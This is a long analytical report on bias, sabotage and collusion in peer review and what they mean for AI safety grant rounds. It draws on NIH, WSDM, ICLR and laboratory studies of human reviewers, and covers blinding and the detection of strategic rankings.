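An extra rating may not prevent sabotage even if it is fair. Suppose an unbiased AI system in the example round gives B a 7.5 and A a 7. If A gives B a 6, B's mean is (6 + 7 + 7.5) / 3 = 6.83, and A still wins the second grant with 7.0. The AI might be more useful as an independent check on A's written reasons. If A claimed that B had left out the cost of computing, for instance, the AI could cite the page of the proposal that listed it.

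To do that, the AI would have to read B's unpublished plans. NIH and the Australian Research Council have banned reviewers from using generative AI, partly because it could breach confidentiality. AAAI addressed this with a contract that barred anyone from storing its submissions or training models on them. Thorne and colleagues ran their model on computers with no outside connection, which is safer but rules out the strongest commercial systems. This choice would be awkward for a safety funder, because the company running the best model might also be the subject of the proposal or employ the applicant's competitors.

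## Whether a close reviewer's knowledge outweighs the bias

Supporters and opponents of excluding close reviewers mostly agree that these reviewers know more and are less impartial, but they disagree about which effect is larger. Economists have tried to measure both effects, mainly in medical research.

### How knowledge can make up for bias

A reviewer's rating can be written as

rating = true quality + bias + random error

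Bias is an amount that the reviewer adds or subtracts whatever the quality. Knowledge makes the random error smaller.

Suppose a funder supports a proposal if its only reviewer rates it above 7. The proposal is equally likely to be good, with a true quality of 8, or mediocre, with a true quality of 6. Random errors in the rating follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points for a distant reviewer and 1 point for a close one.

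| Reviewer | Chance of funding a good proposal | Chance of funding a mediocre one | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, no bias | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Close, no bias | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Close, adds 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| Close, adds 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Close, adds 1.5 | 99% | 69% | 65% |
| Close, subtracts 1 | 50% | 2% | 74% |

A close reviewer whose bias adds half a point approves many more good proposals than the distant reviewer, and no more mediocre ones. The distant reviewer becomes the better choice only when the bias exceeds about 1.3 points in either direction. Favouritism and hostility of the same size cause the same number of mistakes here, but the funder is more likely to notice mistakes from favouritism, because it can watch a mediocre project fail but never sees what a wrongly rejected project would have achieved.

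A bias of known size would do no harm. If the funder knew that a reviewer always added 1 point, it could require a score of 8 from that reviewer and get 84% of its decisions right. In practice the funder has to guess the size of the bias, and the coin-jar experiment on disclosure suggests that people guess too low.

### Li's study of NIH committees

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), by the economist Danielle Li, is the most detailed attempt to separate the effects of a close reviewer's knowledge and bias. Li studied 93,558 applications for NIH's main project grant, the R01, between 1992 and 2005. NIH's rules already excluded co-authors and colleagues, so she used a looser definition of closeness, counting a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

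Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison could not have separated merit from favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. Permanent members have more influence, partly because each typically writes the initial assessment of eight to ten applications, compared with one or two for a temporary member. The two groups had similar publication records and often included the same people at different times, so a citation from a permanent member should not signal a better application than one from a temporary member.

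Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. R01 applicants have usually done much of the research before they apply, and they often publish it even if NIH turns them down. She matched each application's title to papers the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers had received by 2008. Among applications with the same score, funded ones did not have systematically more citations than unfunded ones, so winning the grant does not seem to have inflated the measure.

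In simplified form, she then estimated

chance of funding = baseline + b × closeness + c × quality + d × closeness × quality

If close reviewers help every applicant equally, regardless of quality, the effect shows up in b, which measures bias. If they make the committee respond more strongly to quality, the effect shows up in d, which measures expertise.

Li found both bias and better judgment. About 21% of applications won funding. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance by 0.7 percentage points, and Li attributed about 0.5 of those points to bias, roughly the gain from 73 more citations. But committees were also better at judging these applicants. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points for an applicant with a close permanent member, compared with 0.67 for one without.

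To find the net effect, Li estimated which applications each committee would have funded if it had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else, removing both the bias and the extra knowledge. About 2,500 decisions would have changed. Close applicants would have received 4.5% fewer grants, and the funded research as a whole would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning they are at least as large.

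This advantage for keeping close reviewers is small, and it comes from a statistical simulation. NIH did not replace any reviewers. The replacements might have been worse than Li's model assumes, or NIH might have found outsiders who learned the subject quickly.

Li found further support for the main result by following the same applicants across meetings where different numbers of reviewers were close to them. Bias from each additional close reviewer again raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points. But the quality of an application hardly predicted funding unless at least one reviewer was close to the applicant. If that is right, a committee of impartial strangers could barely tell stronger applications from weaker ones among applicants with similar records.

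The committees also varied far more than closeness could explain. In a quarter to a third of them, better-cited applications were less likely to win. Some of these committees may have had another aim, such as supporting new investigators. At the median committee, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised the chance of funding by about 6.3%, and ignoring closeness would have lowered this to 4.7%. A funder might therefore gain more from finding and fixing its worst panels than from changing its rules on closeness.

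### What an average bias can hide

Li estimated the average effect of close reviewers, which can hide the fact that some raise ratings and others lower them. Suppose 80% of close reviewers add 1 point to a rating and 20% subtract 1.5. The average bias is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = +0.5, which looks like mild favouritism, but one applicant in five faces a serious penalty. The funder can't correct for this by subtracting half a point from every close reviewer's rating.

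Her definition of closeness may also miss some hostile reviewers. Scientists do cite their rivals, but a reviewer who thinks a whole line of research is misguided may never cite it, and would then count as distant.

Li's calculation also covers only people who applied. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she warned that a field that looks like an old boys' club may deter students from minorities or rural institutions from entering it. Established researchers can be discouraged too. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expects bias against her field would put as much effort into her work or her application. A funder could therefore improve the quality of this year's grants by 3% but lose more than that over a decade, as people with unfamiliar ideas stop applying.

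### When closeness lowers the rating

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) found that reviewers in a grant competition at an American medical school were harder on research close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped to run the competition, which was on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and gave each one 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, which produced 2,130 ratings, or about 14 per proposal. The proposals were short, each had a single author, and the reviewers did not know who had written them.

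The close and distant reviewers of a proposal read the same text and were assigned at random, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come from the reviewers, however good the proposal was. Closer reviewers gave lower ratings. Differences in closeness accounted for up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is a lot when ratings typically varied by about 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. If the school had ranked the proposals by their closest reviewers' ratings, the proposals would have moved by more than 30 places on average.

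Boudreau and colleagues argue that specialists notice more faults. Someone who has worked with a particular hormone assay knows how it can go wrong and can spot problems in a plan that looks reasonable to an outsider. The researchers considered whether reviewers were protecting their own interests and concluded that the overall pattern did not fit that explanation. Hidden names would also have made it harder to target a particular competitor, though a specialist might still have wanted to hold back research on the topic.

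A smaller study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, had a similar result. According to Krisch's *Tough Crowd*, the harshest critiques in that study often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

Harsher ratings may be more accurate, but they can still distort a competition. In the example round, if topic partners rate 1 point lower than outsiders, every mean falls by half a point and the order stays the same. But suppose the funder bars E and F from reviewing each other because they recently wrote a paper together. Both then get two outsiders and gain half a point on everyone else, which equals the gap between second and third place. A recusal rule can therefore favour people with conflicts of interest even when every reviewer is honest.

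Reviewers also gave lower ratings to the most novel proposals, although a little novelty raised a proposal's rating. The penalty for high novelty was about as large as the effect of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread ideas that don't fit the accepted framework. However, they could not randomise novelty as they had reviewers, so they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Neither finding settles whether close reviewers make better decisions, because the experiment did not measure how the research turned out.

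Later experiments have not filled that gap. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found 52 published experiments in working peer review systems through 2025. Many changed how much effort reviewers put in or whether they took part, but had little effect on their judgments, which depended more on the choice of reviewer. None of the experiments measured true scientific quality, so none could show which reviewers were right. Boudreau also notes that specialists may disagree because their training leads them to notice different things, especially in new areas where they share fewer standards. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be knowledge that other reviewers lack.

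### Personal ties

Studies have found more consistently that personal connections raise ratings. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, used data from the journal publisher PLOS and found that reviewers who were closer to the authors in the co-authorship network gave more favourable ratings.

Applicants who can suggest their own reviewers can create such connections on purpose. Severin and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers nominated by applicants to the Swiss National Science Foundation gave higher scores than reviewers the foundation chose. This supports the Alignment Journal's plan to invite at most one reviewer suggested by the authors.

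Wennerås and Wold (1997) examined applications for Swedish postdoctoral fellowships in medicine. Applicants with a personal tie to a committee member received higher competence ratings than their publications would predict, and men received higher ratings than comparable women. About a decade later, Sandström and Hällsten re-examined Swedish medical grants and no longer found the disadvantage for women, but applicants with ties to reviewers still did better.

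A higher rating for a connected applicant does not prove favouritism. Li points out that a committee that rejects most applications needs strong evidence to fund one, and it can reasonably give more weight to praise from someone who knows the work. Connected applicants would then win more often even if everybody were honest. A former colleague might also know that an applicant with few publications spent two years building a tool the whole laboratory uses. To show favouritism, a study has to find that connections help weak applicants as well as strong ones, so Li needed a separate measure of quality.

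Still, ratings may rise with personal closeness because a friend usually wants the applicant to succeed and has little to gain from a rejection. People linked through co-authors also tend to share methods and assumptions, so they may sincerely admire work that an equally able stranger would question.

Reviewing a proposal close to one's own work can push a rating either way. The reviewer may want more money and attention for the topic, or may be competing with the applicant for both. A specialist also sees more of a proposal's faults, and more of its merits if they are hard for outsiders to recognise. At NIH, reviewers knew who the applicants were and had found their work worth citing, and close applicants did better on average. At the medical school, reviewers saw only anonymous proposals and gave lower ratings to those closer to their own work. These results are compatible, because a reviewer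 might find more faults in a close proposal and still argue for funding it, knowing that the applicant can fix them.

### Applying this to AI safety

Li's result supports keeping reviewers who work on the applicant's topic. It doesn't support letting housemates, close friends or recent co-authors vote, because NIH had already excluded reviewers with the most obvious personal ties before she measured anything. For the same reason, the NIH data can't be used to estimate how much a friend's bias would harm funding decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft needed a different argument for letting managers vote on grants to close friends.

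Panel size also matters. The average applicant in Li's data had been cited by two reviewers out of 30. A specialist who exaggerated had to persuade a large group, and another member often knew enough to object. An AI safety round with two or three reviewers may have only one specialist and nobody able to catch the exaggeration. But a lone specialist's knowledge is also more valuable, especially when the agenda is new to outsiders. The balance between knowledge and bias could therefore easily differ from the one at NIH in either direction.

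It would be hard to measure whether a close reviewer's knowledge outweighs the bias, because citations are a poor guide to what an AI safety project achieves. A paper on making language models follow instructions might get thousands of citations from people who only want more useful products, while a report that leads one company to delay a dangerous release might get none. Much alignment research is published as forum posts, which citation databases may miss.

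If most researchers in a field favour one agenda, they will both fund it and cite it, so their bias will look like good judgment. Li acknowledged that her measure would not detect a bias shared by the whole scientific community. This is a greater concern in a young field with a few dominant agendas than across all of biomedicine.

Her way of judging rejected applications would not transfer well either. It worked because R01 applicants had nearly finished some of the research. Someone who sends a funder a short expression of interest, or proposes to found a new organisation, may have nothing to publish if rejected.

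The field is also too small for a study to detect an effect like the one Li found at NIH. Suppose the Alignment Project's roughly 800 first-round applications had divided evenly between those with and without a close reviewer. With 60 grants awarded, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference in success rates only if the difference is at least five percentage points. Li attributed about half a percentage point to bias. Several funders could pool many years of records, but their criteria have changed so often that the comparison would be hard to interpret.

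There seems to be no comparable study of AI safety funding, but an experiment like the medical school's is feasible. It used 150 short proposals and 142 reviewers, and a large safety funding round could easily match that. A funder could send its expressions of interest to extra reviewers at random, with the names removed, and see whether people working on control evaluations score proposals about control evaluations higher or lower than other reviewers do. To learn whose scores were more accurate, the funder would have to find out two or three years later what both the successful and the rejected applicants had done, and ask people from several rival agendas to judge the results.

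## How often reviewers favour allies or mark down rivals

Safeguards have drawbacks even when nobody would have cheated. In the example round, A's sabotage means the second grant goes to a 7.0 proposal instead of a 7.5 one. Suppose a safeguard would prevent this but remove close reviewers, lowering the quality of the funded proposal by an average of 0.05 points per round. The safeguard is worth having only if A would otherwise cheat in more than one round in ten (0.05 / 0.5).

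Nobody knows how often reviewers favour allies or mark down rivals, because a harsh rating may be honest and a favourable one may reflect shared expertise. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers also can't rerun a real conference with the same papers and reviewers but with everyone behaving honestly.

Some reviewers may harm their rivals without meaning to. A blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, argues that experts may be rejecting good papers that expose flaws in their own earlier work because they can't believe they were wrong. The post is one person's opinion and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

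### The art exhibition game

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running their own competition. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, had 144 people draw pictures on a computer and submit them to exhibitions of their choice. In each round, participants rated three pictures by other people from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them, and the exhibitions displayed the highly rated pictures. The game lasted 30 rounds, with prizes of up to 80 Swiss francs, according to Times Higher Education.

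In one version, every displayed picture earned a fixed reward. In the competitive version, the artists whose pictures were displayed shared the reward. If four artists shared 12 francs, for example, each would get 3, but if one of them were kept out, the others would get 4 each. This gave participants a reason to mark down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own.

Many reviewers marked down rivals on purpose, Balietti wrote in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation). Reviewers also agreed with one another less when they were competing. Competition raised the rejection rate by 20%, according to RealKM (2016), but the displayed pictures were no better on average. The researchers checked this with 23,627 ratings from 620 people online who had nothing to gain. Competition made the pictures more varied, but reviewers turned down more of the good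 ones.

This is good evidence that competition can make people rate unfairly, but we can't infer from it how many professional reviewers do so. A low rating for a drawing needs no justification, whereas a conference reviewer has to give reasons that an area chair will read. The participants also had no professional reputation to lose. On the other hand, they were competing for small prizes, while a researcher may be competing for a job or several years of funding.

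In another laboratory experiment, *Conflict of Interest in Third-Party Reviews*, reviewers who could profit from a firm's rival wrote biased reports on the firm's product, and the firm then invested too little. Research applicants might similarly put less work into a proposal if they expected a rival to review it.

### Detecting strategic rankings

*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) studied how people cheat when they have to rank submissions instead of rating them. Reviewers can always help their own chances by rating every competitor as low as possible, but a ranking has to put someone first, so a reviewer who cheats must decide which competitors to help.

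In one experiment, 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University played a ranking game. Each game had 20 players, with values from 1 to 20 representing the quality of their submissions. Players knew their own value and those of four others, whom they had to rank. They were told to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. They played four rounds against honest bots, with feedback after each, and a fifth against one another.

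In the first round, about half of the players whose strategy was clear reversed the correct order, which does not help on average. By the fourth round, 96% had found the better strategy of putting their closest competitors last. Suppose a player with a value of 10 must rank four others by value. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2, but this strategy gives 2, 16, 7, 12. The player with 12 comes last because they are the most dangerous competitor, and the player with 2 comes first because they are no threat.

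Stelmakh and colleagues then tried to detect the cheating. Their test calculates how much each reviewer's ranking helped the reviewer's own submission, compared with a random ranking of the same competitors. It adds up these advantages, then repeats the calculation many times after shuffling which submission belongs to which reviewer. If reviewers are honest, their rankings should help their own submissions about as much as anyone else's. The test reports cheating only if the real total is more favourable than about 95% of the shuffled totals, which limits false alarms to 5%.

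The table shows how often the test raised an alarm. Nearly every player was cheating in every round, so a perfect test would have scored 100% throughout.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With honest rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test worked well in the first four rounds when it had honest rankings to compare with the players' own. The researchers blame the poor result in the fifth round on an unlucky assignment of players, because the test did better in simulations of many other assignments.

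Without honest rankings, the test did little better than chance. It checks whether a ranking helps the reviewer who submitted it, and putting close competitors last may not help when everyone else is cheating too. A funder could get honest rankings from outside experts, but if it had enough of them, it could let them choose the winners instead. Recruiting them for a single round would make more sense, to find out whether the funder has a problem that justifies a permanent safeguard such as a partition.

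The test can show that a group contains cheats, but it cannot identify them. It also assumes that a reviewer's honest opinions are unrelated to their own submission, which would be doubtful in AI safety. Someone who proposes research on control evaluations may sincerely think that competing agendas are a waste of money, and the test could wrongly flag this opinion as cheating.

The experiment shows that people can learn an effective way to cheat in a few rounds. Because the instructions told participants to cheat, it does not show how many would do so unprompted.

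### Reviewers with their own submissions

Real conferences offer some evidence about reviewers who are also competitors. *An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias* (2006) analysed 7,383 sets of ratings for 1,983 posters submitted to three annual conferences of a professional society. Reviewers who had submitted posters gave lower average ratings than reviewers who had not. Posters with at least one reviewer among their authors received higher ratings than other posters.

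We would expect both results if reviewers marked down competitors and favoured one another, but there are innocent explanations. The study was designed to test people's tendency to think they are better than average. Reviewers who overestimate their own posters and use them as a standard will mark everyone else harshly without meaning to cheat. The society may also have chosen its reviewers from among its better researchers, who would produce better posters.

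A large conference could investigate this more carefully by comparing ratings of the same paper. In the first phase of its 2026 review process, AAAI assigned each paper one "reciprocal" reviewer, presumably someone who had to review because they had submitted a paper, and two other reviewers. If the reciprocal reviewers consistently gave lower ratings than the other two, differences in paper quality could not explain it. Differences in experience still might, and some of the other reviewers may have submitted papers too. AAAI does not seem to have published such a comparison.

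### Collusion rings

There is more direct evidence that some reviewers favour their allies. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman drew attention to collusion rings in his field, whose members arrange to review one another's papers and recommend accepting them. He argued that better ways of assigning papers would remove one way to collude, but that conferences might never hold colluders to account without better tools for investigating them.

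Another computer scientist, T. N. Vijaykumar, had described a chat group of a few dozen authors who avoided co-authoring papers, and even gave up credit for papers they had worked on, so that conference software would not record a conflict of interest and they could review one another later. If this account is accurate, the usual rule against reviewing recent co-authors would miss people who deliberately evade it.

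The most recent case is at AAAI's 2027 conference. In an August 2026 letter to its community, AAAI (2026) reported evidence that people might be coordinating bids outside the conference's platform so they could review one another's papers. It referred the reports to its ethics process, in addition to introducing the new assignment rules and audits described earlier.

The letter reminded authors that arranging reciprocal reviews to inflate scores could lead to penalties from rejection of their papers to bans of several years. It did not announce any sanctions or say how many people were suspected. AAAI also acknowledged that reciprocal pairs can arise naturally, especially among people with narrow expertise, so the pairs alone don't prove collusion.

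These cases show that collusion happens but not how common it is. We don't know how many rings avoided detection, and a few dozen people would be a tiny fraction of the reviewers in computer science. Known cases probably also underrepresent sabotage, because a reviewer can mark down a rival without an accomplice or any messages. Colluders have to contact one another, and one of them may leak the messages or report the group, as seems to have happened at AAAI.

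The harm depends on more than how many reviewers cheat. Dhull and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a small share of strategic reviewers can significantly lower the average quality of accepted papers. But in the two simulations of collusive bidding described earlier, collusion had little effect on average quality, although individual authors still lost their places.

### Why most flagged reviewers may be innocent

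Conferences can search their records for colluders. Software might flag two people who bid for each other's papers much more eagerly than expected from their expertise, or who give each other higher ratings than the other reviewers do. But even a fairly accurate test will flag many innocent people if colluders are rare.

Suppose 1% of a conference's 5,000 reviewers collude. A test that catches 80% of colluders will find 40 of the 50. If it also flags 5% of honest reviewers, it will wrongly flag about 248 of the other 4,950. Only about 14% of its flags (40 of 288) are then correct. The table compares this with a conference where collusion is more common and with a test that wrongly flags fewer honest reviewers. All three rows assume the test catches 80% of colluders.

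| Reviewers who collude | Honest reviewers flagged | Colluders caught | Honest people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 40 | 248 | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 200 | 238 | 46% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 40 | 25 | 62% |

At the rates in the first row, a conference with as many reviewers as AAAI 2026 (24,854 in its first phase) would wrongly flag about 1,230 of them, so it could not justify banning everyone it flagged.

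Organisers could run a second test on the people flagged by the first, such as checking their ratings after checking their bids. If the two tests had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 32 of the 40 colluders and only about 12 of the honest reviewers would fail both, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because two honest people who share a research agenda may bid for each other's papers and also admire them.

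The detector that Zhou and colleagues tested also flagged shared interests as collusion. When the researchers looked only at the strongest bids, its flags were more reliable, but it missed most of the colluders.

A flag is therefore more useful as a reason to look again than as proof. An area chair could read the review closely or ask for another, which would do little harm to an innocent reviewer. A conference that wanted to ban someone would need stronger evidence, such as messages arranging the exchange.

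### What might differ in an AI safety grant round

None of this research measured cheating in AI safety grant rounds, so what follows is inference from the incentives.

Sabotage is a poor strategy at a large conference. If a reviewer gets a paper rejected that would have been accepted, and its place goes to one of 500 borderline papers, the chance that the reviewer's own paper takes it is about 1 in 500. But in the example round, A can win a grant by marking down one proposal. Reviewers who had never bothered to cheat at a conference might therefore be tempted in a small grant round. Low rates of sabotage at conferences, even if somebody measured them, would not be very reassuring to a funder that used applicants as reviewers.

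Applicants in a small field also know more about their competition. The students in Stelmakh and colleagues' game needed to know their own value and their competitors' to choose the best strategy. An applicant who has followed the other teams' work for years can make a good guess at both.

The sums are also larger, and a team's existence could depend on a grant from a programme like Project Tailwind. That increases the temptation to cheat, but with that much money involved, the funder is also more likely to investigate a surprising review.

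Repeated contact could make reviews more or less fair. People who expect to review one another again can trade favours or take revenge, and in the art exhibition game, unfair reviews became more common over time. But a researcher who will need the same colleagues and funders for the next decade has more to lose from a reputation for dishonesty. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* found that cooperation made reviews more accurate when players solved exam-style problems and reviewed one another's solutions. Exam problems have correct answers, though, so it is much easier to tell when a reviewer has wrongly approved a friend's solution than when one has wrongly approved a friend's research proposal.

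Most of the field's philanthropic money goes through staff or recommenders who usually have no proposal of their own in the round. They can't do what A does in the example round, so favouritism towards friends and former colleagues is probably the larger risk there. Sabotage is a greater concern when applicants review one another or when a funder asks an applicant's competitor for an opinion.

A funder could try to measure sabotage by having each proposal rated by one competitor and one person outside the round. If one competitor in ten lowered their rating by 3 points, the competitors' average would fall by 0.3. If individual ratings vary by about 1.7 points, as they did in the medical school experiment, the funder would need roughly 500 proposals for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 100 proposals, it would probably miss the difference.

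## Whether hiding names prevents favouritism in a small field

Reviewers can favour a friend only if they know which submission is the friend's, so organisers could try removing authors' names, which is called author blinding. Most big AI conferences also hide reviewers' names from authors, so that reviewers can criticise a paper without fear of reprisal. Double-blind review hides both sets of names, while single-blind review hides only the reviewers' names.

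### A trial with both kinds of reviewer

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared it with double-blind review on 500 papers. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and let only one group see the authors' names and institutions. Nearly every paper got two reviewers from each group.

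They used the blinded reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then calculated how much a well-known author or institution raised the odds that an unblinded reviewer would recommend acceptance. The last column of the table applies these figures to a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of being recommended.

| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a positive score |
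|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |
| Famous author (at least 100 papers, three of them at WSDM) | 1.63 | 41% |
| Author at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 40% |
| Authors mostly from the reviewer's country | 1.15 | 33% (could be chance) |

Names also affected who reviewed what. Unblinded reviewers bid for 22% fewer papers, and their bids slightly favoured top universities and companies.

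The exact figures are doubtful. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) showed that under plausible conditions the trial's statistical test produces too many false positives, partly because of errors in measuring paper quality. Two blinded reviewers of the same WSDM paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top companies were better in ways that the blinded reviewers missed, an unblinded reviewer who noticed the difference would look biased.

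Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers an invented paper, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable than those who did not, although everyone had the same text.

These experiments are good evidence that reputation influences reviewers, but they did not measure friendship. The WSDM trial also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers.

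Hiding authors' names makes conflicts of interest harder to manage, because reviewers can't declare a tie to someone whose name they can't see. WSDM recorded conflicts for 59 of its 121 unblinded reviewers and 47 of its 121 blinded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because reviewers had too little information to assess authors' conflicts. Organisers still know the names, so their software can compare profiles. But to catch ties that leave no record, such as a shared home, they would have to ask reviewers in advance to list the people they have such ties with.

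### When the authors' names are already public

Removing the names from a submission may not hide them if the paper is already online. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found that 37.8% of the 13,726 papers that ICLR accepted or rejected in 2026 had appeared as preprints before review began. They compared these papers with the 48.8% that had not been posted as preprints before the decisions.

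In both groups, authors from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings, as we would expect if they wrote better papers. But ratings rose more steeply with prestige when a preprint was available. The extra rise from the least to the most prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, depending on which authors the analysis counted. The 0.06 figure, which used only the first author, could easily be due to chance.

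Authors who post preprints early tend to come from more prestigious institutions, so Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit. However, many reviewers presumably never looked for the preprint, and the effect on those who did could be larger than the average.

Zhao and colleagues also had five AI models rate 600 of the papers with different descriptions of the author. Four rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the prompt described a senior, highly cited researcher instead of a less established one. A conference that uses AI reviews should therefore hide names from the model too.

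### Removing names from grant applications

NIH tested whether hiding grant applicants' identities would narrow the gap in scores between Black and White applicants. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 applications that NIH had already reviewed. Six new reviewers scored each application, three reading the original and three reading a version without names, institutions and other identifying details. NIH's scale runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

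| Lead applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Black applicants | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| 400 White applicants with similar applications | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| 400 White applicants chosen at random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the gap, entirely because White applicants' scores got worse. The main test, specified in advance, could not rule out chance (p = 0.17), but a secondary test using the random sample showed a clear difference.

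Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may have been giving established scientists credit for their reputations, in which case blinding made the scores fairer. Or the redacted applications may have lost useful information. For example, a leading user of a technique might have relied on their name to show they could use it, instead of describing the method. If so, applicants would learn to write differently and the effect would disappear.

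The redaction often failed to hide who had applied. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of the redacted reviews, guessed wrongly in 6.1% and did not guess in the rest. If three reviewers each independently had a 21.6% chance of recognising the applicant, at least one would do so for about 52% of applications. Wrong guesses matter too, because a reviewer might reward or punish one applicant for another's reputation.

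Redacting and checking each application took 4 to 12 hours. At that rate, the Alignment Project would have needed roughly 400 to 1,200 hours for its 101 shortlisted proposals. Applicants could redact their own applications, but a well-known applicant would have little reason to do it thoroughly.

Grant proposals are also harder to blind than papers because reviewers have to consider the applicants' record. NIH's criteria included the investigators and their environment, and AISI asked whether the team was likely to deliver. The evidence that a plan is feasible is often the team's own earlier results. About 28% of the reviewers who read redacted applications disagreed that anonymous applications could get a fair and competent review.

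### Judging the plan before the team

Nakamura and colleagues suggest investigating two-stage reviews, in which reviewers judge the science before learning who would do it. A funder might lock reviewers' scores for an anonymous plan, then reveal the names and ask the reviewers whether the team could carry it out.

The second stage could bring the favouritism back. If the team's record counted for half of the total, a reviewer who added 2 points to a friend's record would raise their overall rating of the application by 1 point. The funder could limit this by using the second stage only to reject teams that clearly couldn't do the work. Reviewers could then no longer use it to rank a friend's application above a better plan, but they could still try to get a rival's rejected, so the funder should require written reasons for a rejection.

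The best stage to try hiding names may be the expression of interest. It is short, so names would be easier to remove, and it is where reviewers' opinions of the applicant matter most. But a funder that selects mainly on the applicant's abilities would lose a lot of information. For instance, when Project Tailwind chooses someone to found an organisation, the founder's abilities may matter more than the first version of the plan.

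### Recognising authors in AI safety

Hiding authors' names is likely to work less well in AI safety than it did at NIH or WSDM. Researchers often discuss ideas on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before submitting a paper or proposal, and a reviewer who follows the topic will remember who wrote the post. The Alignment Journal makes anonymity impossible by requiring a public preprint under the authors' names.

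Even when an applicant hasn't published a post or preprint about the work, their friends and former colleagues are the reviewers most likely to recognise it, because they have probably already heard about it. Hiding names can stop a stranger from being impressed by a famous name, but funders still need to require friends to recuse themselves or disclose the relationship.

Hiding names also does little about rivalry. In the example round, A can mark down a strong proposal without knowing who wrote it. A can probably also tell which proposal is B's, because B is the only other applicant on A's topic.

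### The ICLR 2026 leak

Reviewers' anonymity failed on a large scale in November 2025, while ICLR's authors and reviewers were discussing papers. A fault in OpenReview let outsiders look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. According to Atoms' *openreview leak 2025*, a vendor's blog post that draws on OpenReview's statement, anyone could use a profile search meant for privileged users to list the people in a particular role at a conference.

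ICLR learned of the fault at 10:09 am US Eastern time on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. But someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, and shortly after noon ICLR heard that the data were circulating. The next morning, its team found that one user had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Some reports said that people might have been exploiting the fault since 11 November.

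ICLR said the data covered 45% of the conference, though 10,000 papers would be just over half of the 19,525 valid submissions it later counted.

ICLR received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. It also found that third parties had harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe reviewers. The organisers wrote in a retrospective that reviewers had felt pressure to change their scores.

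The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would be too much work. Instead, they froze the discussion and restored every review and score to what it had been before the discussion began. They also gave each paper a new area chair, whose name had not leaked. The new chairs read the original reviews and the discussion, and had to judge how the discussion would probably have ended. ICLR and OpenReview banned the person who had spread the names, and ICLR rejected papers by authors and reviewers who had tried to collude.

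Restoring the old scores removed the effects of bribes and threats, but it also undid honest changes of mind. A reviewer who had raised a score because the authors answered an objection had to rely on the new chair to notice. ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but a similar overall pattern across more than 13,000 papers can't rule out unfair decisions on individual ones.

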